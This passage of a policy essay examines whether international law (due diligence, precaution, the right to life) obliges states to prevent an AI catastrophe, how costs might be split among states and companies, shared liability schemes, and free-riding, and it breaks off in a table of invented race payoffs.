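The duty to prevent harm requires due diligence, which means that a state must take all measures reasonably available to it but need not succeed. The ICJ set out this standard in 2007 in a case about genocide. It held that Serbia had failed to do what it could to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, though it did not attribute the massacre itself to Serbia. Serbia's duty came from the Genocide Convention, so the case shows that due diligence applies beyond environmental law, but not that it applies to every danger.

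In 2025 the Court explained what due diligence involves for climate change. A state needs laws, administrative procedures and a way to enforce them against private companies as well as public bodies. It has to look for scientific information about the risk, use readily available technology to reduce it, and take account of international standards, including some that are not binding. It should assess particularly significant projects in advance, and sometimes it must notify and consult other states. How much a state must do also depends on its resources and abilities.

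If the same standard applied to AI, a government would probably need the power to inspect frontier developers, staff who can test their models, and a procedure for warning other countries after a dangerous incident. A government would struggle to argue that a voluntary promise like the White House accord is enough. The EU's formal rules would come closer to the standard, though Kenya's lawyers might question whether 36 staff can evaluate the most capable models with the vigilance the Court expects.

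The due diligence duty to look for information also removes a government's incentive to stay ignorant. Under the Corfu Channel rule, a government might be safer if it never asked what its companies were doing, because it is responsible only for what it knowingly allows. Luo (2026) proposes using the due diligence standard to control AI-assisted "grey-zone" operations, hostile acts that fall short of an armed attack. Governments would act early, through the companies that supply the computing power AI needs, rather than relabel these operations as uses of force or wait to assign liability after the damage.

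### The duty to cooperate

No state can stabilise the climate by itself, and the Court concluded that cooperation is "a pressing need and a legal obligation". States must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action, though they do not have to sign a treaty. They can choose how to cooperate, but they may not use that freedom to avoid cooperating, or treat their efforts as voluntary contributions exempt from scrutiny. This legal duty resembles the moral duty to organise that Collins defends.

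A duty to cooperate would still let governments disagree widely about AI. Trump and Xi would not break it merely by rejecting Amodei's plan, since they could offer another. A government that refused every proposal and suggested none would be harder to defend. It is less clear that the duty covers AI at all. The UN Charter commits states to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, which is broad enough to include an AI disaster. But the customary duty that the Court identified as having definite content was a duty to cooperate to protect the environment.

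### The right to life

Most states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to life. A state must not kill people arbitrarily and must take steps to protect them from other dangers, including those companies create. The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the covenant, interprets this as a duty of due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and a state can violate this duty even if nobody dies.

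The European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar duty. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. The European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life, because officials knew of the risk and did not do enough about it. The same issue could arise if a government had been warned about an AI company's dangerous experiment. The UN human rights office has also recommended that states check for human rights risks from an AI system's design through its operation, according to CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*.

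Human rights law is useful here because it is not limited to the environment and people can sometimes bring complaints themselves. However, the threat has to be reasonably foreseeable, and scientists disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong try to overcome that difficulty in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025). They rely on the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument has five steps.

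1. AI may threaten humanity with extinction, though scientists disagree about whether it does.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law.
3. The principle applies beyond the environment.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from grave threats, and precaution extends this obligation to uncertain ones.

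They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

Druzin and colleagues first argue that AI meets the usual legal threshold, a threat of serious or irreversible damage, because so many leading experts are alarmed. For this, they do not need to show that extinction is likely. They compare AI with climate change in the early 1990s, when small island states feared there would be no proof until the disaster happened.

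For the second step, they cite treaties on the ozone layer, the climate, the sea and biodiversity, which all contain the precautionary principle in some form. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw "a trend" towards making it customary law. But they also cite a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that, in a 2006 ruling on European restrictions on genetically modified products, observed that lawyers were still debating the principle's status and that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law.

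The ICJ's climate opinion has made that observation partly out of date. The Court named precaution among the principles that guide how states should interpret and apply the relevant rules, but said that such principles are not standalone obligations under the climate treaties. Precaution therefore has firmer standing than it had in 2006, but as an aid to applying other duties. The second step is sound only if "general principle" means an aid of this kind.

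The third step is weaker. Druzin and colleagues note that states have written precaution into agreements on dangerous chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. EU judges have applied the precautionary principle to public health and consumer safety. Druzin and colleagues also argue that the principle was meant to protect people from the start, since its best-known source, the 1992 Rio Declaration, puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. But they also cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who concluded in 2007 that the principle covers only the environment in general international law. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body likewise said that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

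Trouwborst's view is hard to dismiss. States accepted precaution for food when they wrote it into a food-safety agreement, but the need to write it in suggests that it did not apply automatically. EU case law does not bind the United States or China. People might want to extend the principle to AI because it is meant to protect human beings, but that does not show that states have agreed to do so. Precaution would be easiest to extend to an AI-assisted pandemic, because states already accept it for some threats to health. A takeover of the world's computers is further from anything they have agreed on.

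The fourth step relies on a double negative in the Rio Declaration, where states agreed not to treat gaps in the science as "a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but does not clearly oblige states to act, though Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade, a former ICJ judge, thought it could. The 2011 Law of the Sea chamber found that a state fails in due diligence if it disregards plausible signs of a risk. Ten years earlier, the Tribunal had told Ireland and the United Kingdom that "prudence and caution" required them to exchange information about the risks of a nuclear fuel plant.

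On the weaker reading, which James Crawford sets out in a standard textbook, precaution can justify regulation but does not require it. Suppose the EU banned an American model and the United States complained under a trade agreement. The EU could defend the ban by citing qualified scientists who consider the model dangerous, even if most disagree, because the WTO's Appellate Body has accepted that a government may rely on respected minority opinion when it protects health. But this reading could not be used to make the EU ban the model, so Druzin and colleagues need the stronger reading to establish a duty to regulate.

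They also discuss an even stricter version, which would require developers to prove that a model is safe before selling it. They think this makes sense for AI because developers have most of the relevant information. But they admit that the idea lacks enough international support. They cite the pulp mills case, in which the ICJ said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. The judges were deciding only what Argentina and Uruguay had to prove in a dispute under their river treaty. A government can still pass a law that requires AI companies to demonstrate safety, but the ruling makes it hard to argue that international law already requires it to do so.

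The climate opinion supports a reading between the two, in which precaution affects how much an existing duty requires but does not create a new one. The Court agreed with the Law of the Sea chamber that ignoring plausible signs of a risk is a failure of due diligence. On this reading, if states already have to prevent cross-border harm from AI, they cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that scientists disagree.

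This makes the fifth step decisive, because states already have a duty to protect the right to life. The Human Rights Committee endorsed a precautionary approach when interpreting this right, but in a passage about the environment. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life protects people from all kinds of threats, so it would be odd to allow precaution against floods but not against AI. They cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Committee considered the danger from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead.

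Human rights bodies have been willing to consider harms that are years away, but mostly from dangers whose existence was not in serious doubt. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had failed to protect Torres Strait Islanders adequately from climate change, violating their rights to home and family life and to their culture. It did not find a violation of their right to life, partly because there was still time for protective measures, which makes the decision less helpful to those who argue that states have a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. The European Court of Human Rights' cases also tend to concern dangers that experts understood well, such as methane at a rubbish tip. The Court relied on precaution most openly in a case about a Romanian gold mine that used cyanide, but the right at stake was private and family life. When police fail to protect a particular person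 from attack, the Court asks whether they knew or should have known of a "real and immediate" risk.

The argument would therefore be stronger if it relied on harms smaller than extinction. Even a government that doubts AI could cause extinction can foresee that AI agents might attack a hospital, especially after the break-ins of summer 2026. Its ordinary duty to protect life from foreseeable threats would then apply, whether or not precaution is a general principle of law. The duties that Druzin and colleagues derive from the case law would mostly suit this narrower purpose. Under them, a state should keep assessing the risks, license and supervise the activity, require practical safety measures, and investigate and prosecute those at fault when people die. These duties leave the form of regulation open, and the European Court also gives governments some choice of means.

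### From the climate to AI

There are good reasons to think a court could apply the reasoning of the climate opinion to AI. The Court traced the duty to prevent environmental harm back to the Corfu Channel case, which was about mines. It also rejected some governments' argument that this duty covers only direct harm from one country to another, and not a diffuse global problem like the climate. A judge who accepts that a rule once applied to a smelter's fumes now covers the whole atmosphere might also accept that it covers software that can cross any border in seconds.

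Responsibility for harm would be easier to trace for AI than for climate change. Every country emits greenhouse gases, which makes it difficult to determine what share of the damage each has caused. Only a few companies in a few countries develop frontier AI, so Kenya would usually know which government should have been supervising the developer, at least until a company published a model for anyone to download and run. The lack of an AI treaty would not by itself defeat a claim, since the Court held that the customary duties apply even to states outside the climate treaties.

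The main objection is that judges are supposed to apply the law that states have made. The Court repeated that it may not anticipate the law before the legislator has made it. To establish a customary duty to prevent harm from AI, a lawyer would have to show that states act as if they have one and accept it as law. Much of their conduct so far suggests otherwise. The White House accord is voluntary, and in 2015 the UN group would only recommend its rule against letting hackers use a state's territory. In the same opinion, the Court also declined to apply the "polluter pays" principle between states because they had not accepted it outside treaties, and it could treat a general duty about AI the same way.

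A court would also struggle to decide how much the duty required. On climate, governments had agreed to limit warming to 1.5°C and had promised national plans that judges could compare with that target. No treaty sets an acceptable level of risk from AI, so a judge who found that the United States had to prevent an AI catastrophe would have no agreed basis for deciding whether outside audits were enough or training had to stop.

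The science differs too, since the risk of an AI catastrophe is in dispute. The Court called the standard of diligence for the climate "stringent" because the risk was "indisputably established", and it relied on the reports of the UN's climate panel. The standard depends on both likelihood and severity, so a defender of a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe can reply that extinction would be so severe that even a small chance of it demands great diligence. But the Court gave no formula for weighing a disputed probability against an immense loss.

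These objections count more against a stringent duty than against a basic one. Even without an agreed target, a government should investigate credible warnings about a company on its territory, stop an attack on another country once it learns of one, and tell the victims. The Corfu Channel rule and the right to life already support much of this. For engineered viruses, the Biological Weapons Convention more specifically requires states to prevent anyone on their territory from developing such weapons. A duty to slow frontier research worldwide would need much more support than present law provides.

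### Who could bring a case

If the hospitals in Kenya did go dark, Kenya would be the obvious claimant. Under the general rules that the Court applied to climate change, an injured state can demand that the responsible state stop the wrongful conduct, not repeat it, and repair the damage, for example by paying compensation. Kenya could establish that the United States broke a duty without showing that it had suffered damage, but to obtain compensation it would have to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between the failure to supervise and the harm.

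That link can be difficult to prove. In the Srebrenica case the ICJ refused to award compensation because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have averted the genocide by doing its duty. The United States could similarly argue that its inspectors would have missed the fault in the agents.

A state that has suffered no injury can sometimes sue as well, if the duty is owed to the whole international community. The Gambia relied on a similar right under the Genocide Convention when it sued Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that duties to protect the climate are of this kind, because all states have an interest in the atmosphere and the high seas. An uninjured state cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can ask the Court to order an end to the breach. This matters for AI because no state could bring a claim after human extinction.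 The Court can also issue binding interim orders when there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. But it has not decided whether any duty concerning AI is owed to all states.

Jurisdiction is a more immediate obstacle. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented, either in general or through a particular treaty. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and China has not given it. Even a successful claimant may have trouble enforcing a judgment. Albania did not settle the compensation it owed Britain in the Corfu Channel case until the 1990s. In 1986 the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment in Nicaragua's favor.

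Druzin and colleagues favour human rights bodies partly because they can already hear complaints. The Human Rights Committee accepts complaints from individuals, but only against states that have joined a separate protocol. The United States has not joined it, and China has not ratified the underlying covenant. The European Court can issue binding judgments and award compensation, but only against European states that belong to its convention. People can complain about the United States to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which can recommend changes but cannot enforce them.

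Victims abroad face another obstacle because a state usually owes human rights duties only to people within its jurisdiction. The Inter-American Court interpreted this broadly in 2017, saying that a state can be responsible for environmental damage to people in another country if the activity that caused it began on that state's territory. The European Court was stricter in 2024, when it rejected a complaint by young people in Portugal about the emissions of 32 other countries. On the same day, it ruled for an association of older Swiss women who had challenged their own government's climate policy. But it did not accept the individual women as victims, because their situation was not serious enough, and it let Switzerland choose the remedy. A European citizen worried about a future AI disaster could expect similar difficulties.

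The most practical route may be for the General Assembly to ask the ICJ what duties states have concerning AI, as it did for climate change. Neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The judges could settle whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm extends beyond the environment, a question on which much of the legal argument depends. Their opinion would not be binding and could not order anyone to stop training a model, but governments and courts regularly rely on such opinions, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq.

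## How the burden divides among states and companies

If the International Court of Justice advised that states must prevent an AI catastrophe, Kenya and the United States would still not know how much of the work each has to do. In *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008), the political philosopher David Miller worries that a duty of everyone binds no one in practice, so he proposes dividing the costs of addressing climate change in two stages. States would first agree on what each owes, and each state would then decide how to share its part among its own people and industries.

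### Four principles

In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), Miller asked how to decide who must put a bad situation right. He doubted that any single principle always gives the right answer, so he considered several ways someone may be connected to the people in trouble, such as having caused the trouble or being able to relieve it. For AI, the main options are to divide the burden by contribution to the danger, by ability to reduce it, by benefit received, or equally.

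Dividing the burden by contribution is familiar from environmental law, where the polluter pays. Miller's first objection to doing this for climate change is that many of the people who emitted the gases are dead, so their descendants would have to pay. This objection mostly doesn't apply to AI, since the companies that built the frontier models still run them, and some of their leaders have warned of the danger since 2023. Measuring contribution is a more serious problem because the catastrophe has not happened, so states would be paying for their contribution to a risk. Two companies with the same number of chips create very different risks if only one of them is careful. Robert Jubb, in *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, also doubts that contributing to a collective harm always creates a special responsibility to its victims.

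Ability seems to explain why the best swimmer on a beach should save a drowning child. But Miller points out that ability combines effectiveness with the burden on the rescuer, and the strongest swimmer might also be the most frightened. A blog post, *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), replies that this burden has nothing to do with capacity, since a rescuer in work clothes has as strong a duty as one in a swimsuit. That is convincing for a ruined suit, but less so for a state that would lose a major export industry. The main objection to ability is that it leaves out how the danger arose. A country that stayed out of the AI race and trained good inspectors could owe more than a reckless country that trained none. Thom Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, similarly objects that under Miller's combined approach, states that caused the suffering may escape the duty to relieve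 it. This matters less with AI, because the states best able to reduce the danger are mostly those whose companies create it. Alex McLaughlin's thesis on climate change makes a similar link, treating ability to pay as a stand-in for historical responsibility.

The benefit principle holds that those who gain from AI should pay to make it safe. However, many of the gains are still to come, and people can benefit from something they never asked for. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and then demand a day's work from everyone who has enjoyed listening, and he thought the listeners owed nothing. If the benefit is surviving a catastrophe, everyone gains from prevention, and the principle gives little reason to charge one country more than another.

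Equal shares are simple but hard to defend. If the 193 members of the UN split a bill of $100 billion equally, each would owe about $518 million, roughly six times Tuvalu's yearly output. Charging every person in the world the same amount would avoid that problem, but the charge of about $12 each would be a much heavier burden for most Kenyans than for most Americans.

Climate law divides responsibility according to both contribution to the problem and ability to address it. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, states accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", citing the pressure that rich societies put on the environment and the technology and money they command. Neither the declaration nor the climate treaty of the same year covers AI, so the formula is at most a model of fairness. Its main weakness is that it assigns no weights to the two factors, so governments can endorse it and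 still disagree about each country's share. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding targets, but only for a list of industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and China, which was not on the list, became the largest emitter within ten years. A fixed list of leading AI states could go out of date even faster.

### Dividing $100 billion

Suppose states decided to spend $100 billion a year on safety research and verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement). The sum is hypothetical, but real data can show how much each state's share depends on the rule for dividing it.

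A common estimate is that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, used these figures in *AI race needs a brake pedal* (The Korea Times, September 2026). The American and Chinese shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which compared the performance of 500 machines in April 2025. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, October 2025), a note for the US Federal Reserve, put the three shares at 74%, 14% and 4.8%. The table uses the rounded figures, the International Monetary Fund's estimates of output for 2026, and UN population estimates.

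| Rule | United States | China | European Union | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power | $75.0 billion | $15.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Share of world output | $25.5 billion | $16.8 billion | $17.8 billion | $39.9 billion |
| Equal amount per person | $4.2 billion | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $73.4 billion |

The United States would save almost $50 billion a year if states divided the bill by output instead of computing power. The EU's bill would more than triple, and the combined bill of all other states would rise eightfold. China would pay roughly the same under every rule, so on these figures it has little reason to prefer one. If states followed the spirit of the climate formula and gave computing power and output equal weight, the United States would pay about $50 billion, China $16 billion, the EU $11 billion and all other states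 combined $22 billion.

Miller expects governments to argue for whichever principle suits them. He sees this as more than hypocrisy, because a government that argues from principle has to give up its preferred position of doing nothing while others act. An American negotiator could defend the output rule as a fair measure of ability to pay, but would then have to accept a quarter of the cost.

Computing power is the better measure of contribution, but the data are poor. Haag's figures cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and he warns that the Chinese numbers are unreliable. More recently, *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. On that estimate, China would owe closer to $10 billion and would prefer this rule after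 all. Epoch AI also estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power through 2025. If each chip raised a country's bill, governments would have another reason to hide chips.

States would also have to decide whether to count chips by location or by owner. Five American companies own an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI lists a planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi that American companies will help operate. If states counted chips by location, the United States could reduce its share of the burden by letting its companies build abroad.

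Output is easier to measure, and if it set the shares, every country would pay the same fraction of its income, just under 0.08%. Even that may be too much for the poorest countries. Miller's own principle for climate change, equal sacrifice, exempts societies where poverty is endemic and divides the cost among the rest so that each loses the same amount of economic growth per head. Exempting poor countries would cost the others little. Under the output rule, sub-Saharan Africa would owe about $2 billion, and if the region paid nothing, the United States would owe only half a billion dollars more.

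### What different states can do

Tasks should largely go to whoever is able to perform them, even if states use another principle to decide who pays. Inspectors, for example, need the legal right to enter a laboratory, which funding alone can't give them.

Only the American and Chinese governments can impose limits on most frontier developers, so they have to inspect those developers and negotiate with each other. Miailhe suggests that they extend their existing talks on financial stability and misuse to cover loss of control and recursive self-improvement. China's task is larger than one would expect from its share of chips because, as Haag notes, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek perform at or near the American level on several tests, despite China's much smaller computing capacity.

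A few other countries can control access to the hardware. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory they need, and Japan supplies many of the specialised materials. Their governments could require buyers to disclose where the chips will run and block sales to any developer that won't admit inspectors. Countries that chips pass through could help by improving customs checks, even if they have no frontier developer. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling.

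Miller's distinction between effectiveness and cost matters for these countries. The Netherlands may be very effective at restricting chip production, but it would lose sales, so the other states should share the loss. Controls that deny chips only to China also serve America's aim of winning the race, and China has little reason to accept them as part of a shared duty. Controls that applied the same safety conditions to every buyer would be easier to justify.

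Middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and the larger European states, have money and experts but far less computing power than the leaders. Miailhe wants them to pool their budgets in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, which would test models and take part in verification. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) similarly recommends that governments build national testing facilities and that international organisations help to pool resources for testing. Miailhe also suggests that middle powers share the cost of training their own models. That is harder to justify on safety grounds, because it could add another competitor to the race. Joint testing would give these countries influence without that drawback.

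Poorer states bear the risks of AI but have little say in its rules. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, argue that AI's benefits are concentrated while its burdens are spread widely, and that many governments in the Global South negotiate with technology companies from a much weaker position. They also warn of "jurisdiction shopping", in which companies move to wherever the rules are weakest. A poor state can reasonably refuse to host a developer fleeing inspection elsewhere, and can report dangerous incidents. In return, it has a strong claim to assistance in protecting its hospitals and to a vote on the rules. Venturini and Meira propose a permanent international mechanism for documenting harm from AI, which would draw on evidence from affected communities and let them be heard before scientists reach a consensus.

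### The complaint about forgone development

Countries can object to giving up AI development to reduce a danger they did not create. A limit on development could protect the position of the countries and companies already ahead, much as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other parties promised not to acquire any.

Most poor countries would lose little from a limit on frontier training. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, used 200,000 chips and had hardware worth $7 billion, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That sum is almost 5% of Kenya's current annual output, and the cost of leading machines was doubling every year. Kenya would lose very little by promising not to build one, but much more if the rules delayed useful tools for its clinics and farms. An agreement should therefore restrict the most dangerous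 training and leave ordinary uses alone. McLaughlin would exempt the emissions that people need for subsistence from limits on greenhouse gases, and AI that meets basic needs could have a similar exemption.

This reply doesn't work for countries such as India, which might have the means to build frontier systems. But a country that hasn't contributed to the danger so far still has no right to endanger everyone now. Similarly, a new factory's owner has no right to poison a river just because older factories did, but can fairly ask their owners to help pay for filters. Latecomers should therefore accept limits, and the leaders should compensate them, for example with cheap access to models and a share in decisions. The leaders would have to provide this from the start. The nuclear powers promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament, and many other states believe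 they have not kept the second promise.

China has the world's second-largest economy, so it can't claim an exemption meant for poor countries, but it could object to a freeze on computing power at today's levels. On Epoch AI's figures, a freeze would leave the United States with about seven times as much computing power as China. Beijing could reasonably insist instead on limits on dangerous capabilities that apply to every developer.

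### Duties of companies

Private companies held about 80% of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, according to Epoch AI. States will therefore meet much of their own duty by regulating companies, and one might conclude, with some reason, that a company owes only what the law requires. Voters can remove a government that accepts too much risk on their behalf, but not a chief executive, so the public should have the final say on how much risk is acceptable.

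Companies have duties even before a government acts. A company that knows its ladders collapse must not sell them, even in a country without safety laws. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not states meet their own obligations. The principles are not a treaty and no court can enforce them directly, but they make it hard for a company to argue that it may do whatever the law doesn't forbid.

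A company has a duty not to expose people to grave danger or mislead them about it, whether or not the state requires this. Its duties to meet exact thresholds, reporting deadlines and inspection procedures depend on the state, because somebody has to choose one standard for everyone. Miailhe writes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that each company chooses its own.

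Some executives reason that restraint is pointless when their rivals will go ahead anyway. Musk said he had held back on humanoid robots and AI until he concluded that the technology would come regardless, and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant". Parfit's two gunmen could have said much the same, and each would still have done wrong. A better version of the argument is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one and achieve nothing, which could excuse it from stopping. The company would still have a duty to admit outside evaluators, report dangerous incidents, and support a law that would bind its rivals as well. These duties become more pressing when the state fails to act, because nobody outside the company can see what it is doing.

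States keep their duty even when companies behave well. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that self-governance will not be enough and that governments have to intervene so that minimum standards apply across the industry. Smaller companies told the researchers that they rarely gave priority to harmful uses of their products and felt less able than the largest companies to deal with such uses.

### Making rivals pay for one another's disasters

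A government can change what companies do by changing how much a disaster would cost them. At present a company can lose no more than it owns. If the damage exceeds what it can pay, lawyers call the company judgment-proof, and the victims bear the rest. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that estimates of the cost of COVID-19 to the United States reach $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale.

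Under his proposal, the other frontier companies would have to cover whatever the responsible company could not pay. A formula would set each company's share according to how risky it is, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already have a comparable arrangement for insurance companies, which help to pay a competitor's policyholders when it fails.

An invented example shows how this would change incentives. Suppose a company can pay at most $200 billion and might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. A safety measure costing $1.5 billion would reduce the chance of that disaster by half a percentage point. The measure is worth buying because it reduces the expected damage by $2.5 billion. But the company's own expected loss falls by only $1 billion, so the company has no financial reason to buy the measure. If its rivals were liable for the remaining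 $300 billion, the measure would reduce their combined expected loss by $1.5 billion. They could offer to pay half its price, which would leave both them and the company better off.

Friedman therefore expects companies to monitor one another, agree on audits and share safety tools they would otherwise have little reason to give away. They might also form a joint insurance fund, as many large American law firms have done, and charge careless members more. Companies know more about their own technology than regulators do and can react faster, so he thinks the arrangement would partly make up for slow regulation.

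The American nuclear industry is a partial precedent for sharing costs among companies. If an accident costs more than one reactor's insurance covers, the operators of other reactors must contribute, up to a legal limit. No accident has yet been expensive enough to require this, so the arrangement is weak evidence of whether rivals would pay after a catastrophe.

An obvious danger is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had run out of money. He admits that this could backfire if the company was close to a safety breakthrough, or if less scrupulous owners bought what was left of it. He also points out that moral hazard already exists, since the public now bears the costs the company can't cover, and that the public has much less power than a rival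 to monitor the company.

The formula for riskiness is a weaker part of the plan. It relies on computing power, model size and revenue, which measure how large a company is but not how careful it is. A large company with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small reckless one, and would gain little by improving its safeguards further. Regulators could add the results of safety tests to the formula, but then they would need the expertise that the plan was meant to make less necessary.

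Close cooperation among rivals could also turn into a cartel that keeps newcomers out. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption to remove doubt. He also concedes that shared liability has no effect unless courts first hold the responsible company liable, which may be difficult if a terrorist used its model or nobody can trace the fault.

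Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws a different lesson from nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable, whether or not it was careless, but only up to a limit, and it would have to carry insurance. Victims would know whom to sue, and insurers would have a reason to check safety. However, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that encourages companies to reduce them. A reply from the Institute for Law & AI accepts that success is not guaranteed but argues for intervening in the insurance market instead of giving up on it.

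No one could pay or receive compensation after human extinction, and paying for even a severe pandemic could bankrupt the whole AI industry. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that governments charge developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk each developer creates. Experts disagree widely about these estimates, but the fee would at least affect companies' decisions while they could still reduce the risk.

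Any of these plans would also need to work across borders. An American law could make OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pay for one another's disasters, but the United States could not easily collect from a Chinese developer. American companies would then bear a cost that their foreign competitors did not, and they would have a strong argument for asking Congress to wait until China adopted a similar law.

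## Why states may leave the work to others

A careful government may still wait for its rivals to regulate AI first. Preventing an AI catastrophe would protect its citizens whichever country did the work, and acting alone would cost it money or let its rivals get ahead in developing AI. If every government reasons this way, none acts, even though all would be better off if they all did.

### Safety as a public good

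A public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose American and Chinese engineers find a way to stop AI agents from taking over computers across the internet. Bolivia's computers would be safer too, and nobody could withdraw that protection even if Bolivia had paid nothing. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that in 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, asked states to recognise AI safety as a global public good. They proposed funds for independent safety research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development.

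Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others. The American economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a group of sensible people may fail to supply something they all want. For example, a safety programme might cost $10 billion and spare each of 50 countries $1 billion in expected damage. Together they would avoid $50 billion in damage, but a country that paid for the whole programme would spend ten times what it saved. Even if they split the bill equally, at $200 million each, a country that withheld its share would keep that money and shrink the programme by 2%, which would expose it to about $20 million in extra damage.

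Olson described two ways a group can overcome free-riding. One member may have so much at stake that it pays for everything. If the United States alone stood to save $15 billion, it would fund the programme by itself, and the other 49 countries could free-ride. Or the group may offer a private reward to those who contribute, as a trade union does when it gives its members cheap insurance. National governments can simply tax people, but no government can tax states. LibreTexts' *Why Is International Cooperation Required* gives the example of fishing on the high seas, where each country has an incentive to take what it can.

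### Asteroids, polio and the climate

Free-riding threatens some public goods more than others. The economist Scott Barrett compares deflecting an asteroid, eradicating polio and limiting climate change in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One successful rocket would save everyone from an asteroid, so only the best single effort matters. Polio can spread again from the last country that has it, so the outcome depends on the weakest effort. The climate depends on the sum of all countries' emissions.

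Safety research is like the asteroid rocket, as long as researchers publish their results. If a laboratory in Toronto discovers a reliable way to tell when a model is lying, a developer in Shenzhen can use it too, and a dozen less reliable methods add little. A rich state might gain enough from such a discovery to pay for the research alone. But a review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that these goods still tend to be in short supply without coordination, because leaders would rather leave the bill to another country that can afford it. Using a published method can also take extra computing power. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A developer in a hurry might leave such a system switched off.

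Restraint by developers is more like cutting emissions, since each company that skips tests or races ahead adds to the total danger. Countries with no frontier developer hardly affect that total, just as Monaco's emissions hardly affect the climate. But if one uncontrolled system could cause a global disaster, restraint becomes more like eradicating polio, because everyone's safety depends on the most reckless developer. Barrett's book *Why cooperate?* has a chapter on mutual restraint, which involves states agreeing on what they ought not to do.

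Security against theft depends on the weakest effort too. A thief who wants a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, will take them from whichever company guards them worst. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This protects the rest of the world much less if a rival with an equally capable model has left similar problems unfixed. But companies have their own reason to invest in security, since the theft of a model can cause its owner large losses, so free-riding should be less of a problem here than with restraint.

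### A race between two states

A state that restrains its developers may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two states each decide whether to race or hold back. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and each state that races adds the same amount to the probability of one. If only one races, it gains 15 from its lead and the other loses 25 from facing a more powerful rival. If both race, neither gets ahead, so there is no gain or loss from a lead and only the danger remains. We can use these invented numbers to work out what a purely self-interested government would do.

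If racing adds 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, it adds 10 to each state's expected loss. A state that races alone therefore ends up with 15 − 10 = 5, and its rival with −25 − 10 = −35. The table shows the results for three levels of risk.

| Risk that each racer adds | Both hold back, each gets | Lone racer gets | State that holds back alone gets | Both race, each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
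| 10 points | 0 | 5 | −35 | −20 |
| 20 points | 0 | −5 | −45 | −40 |
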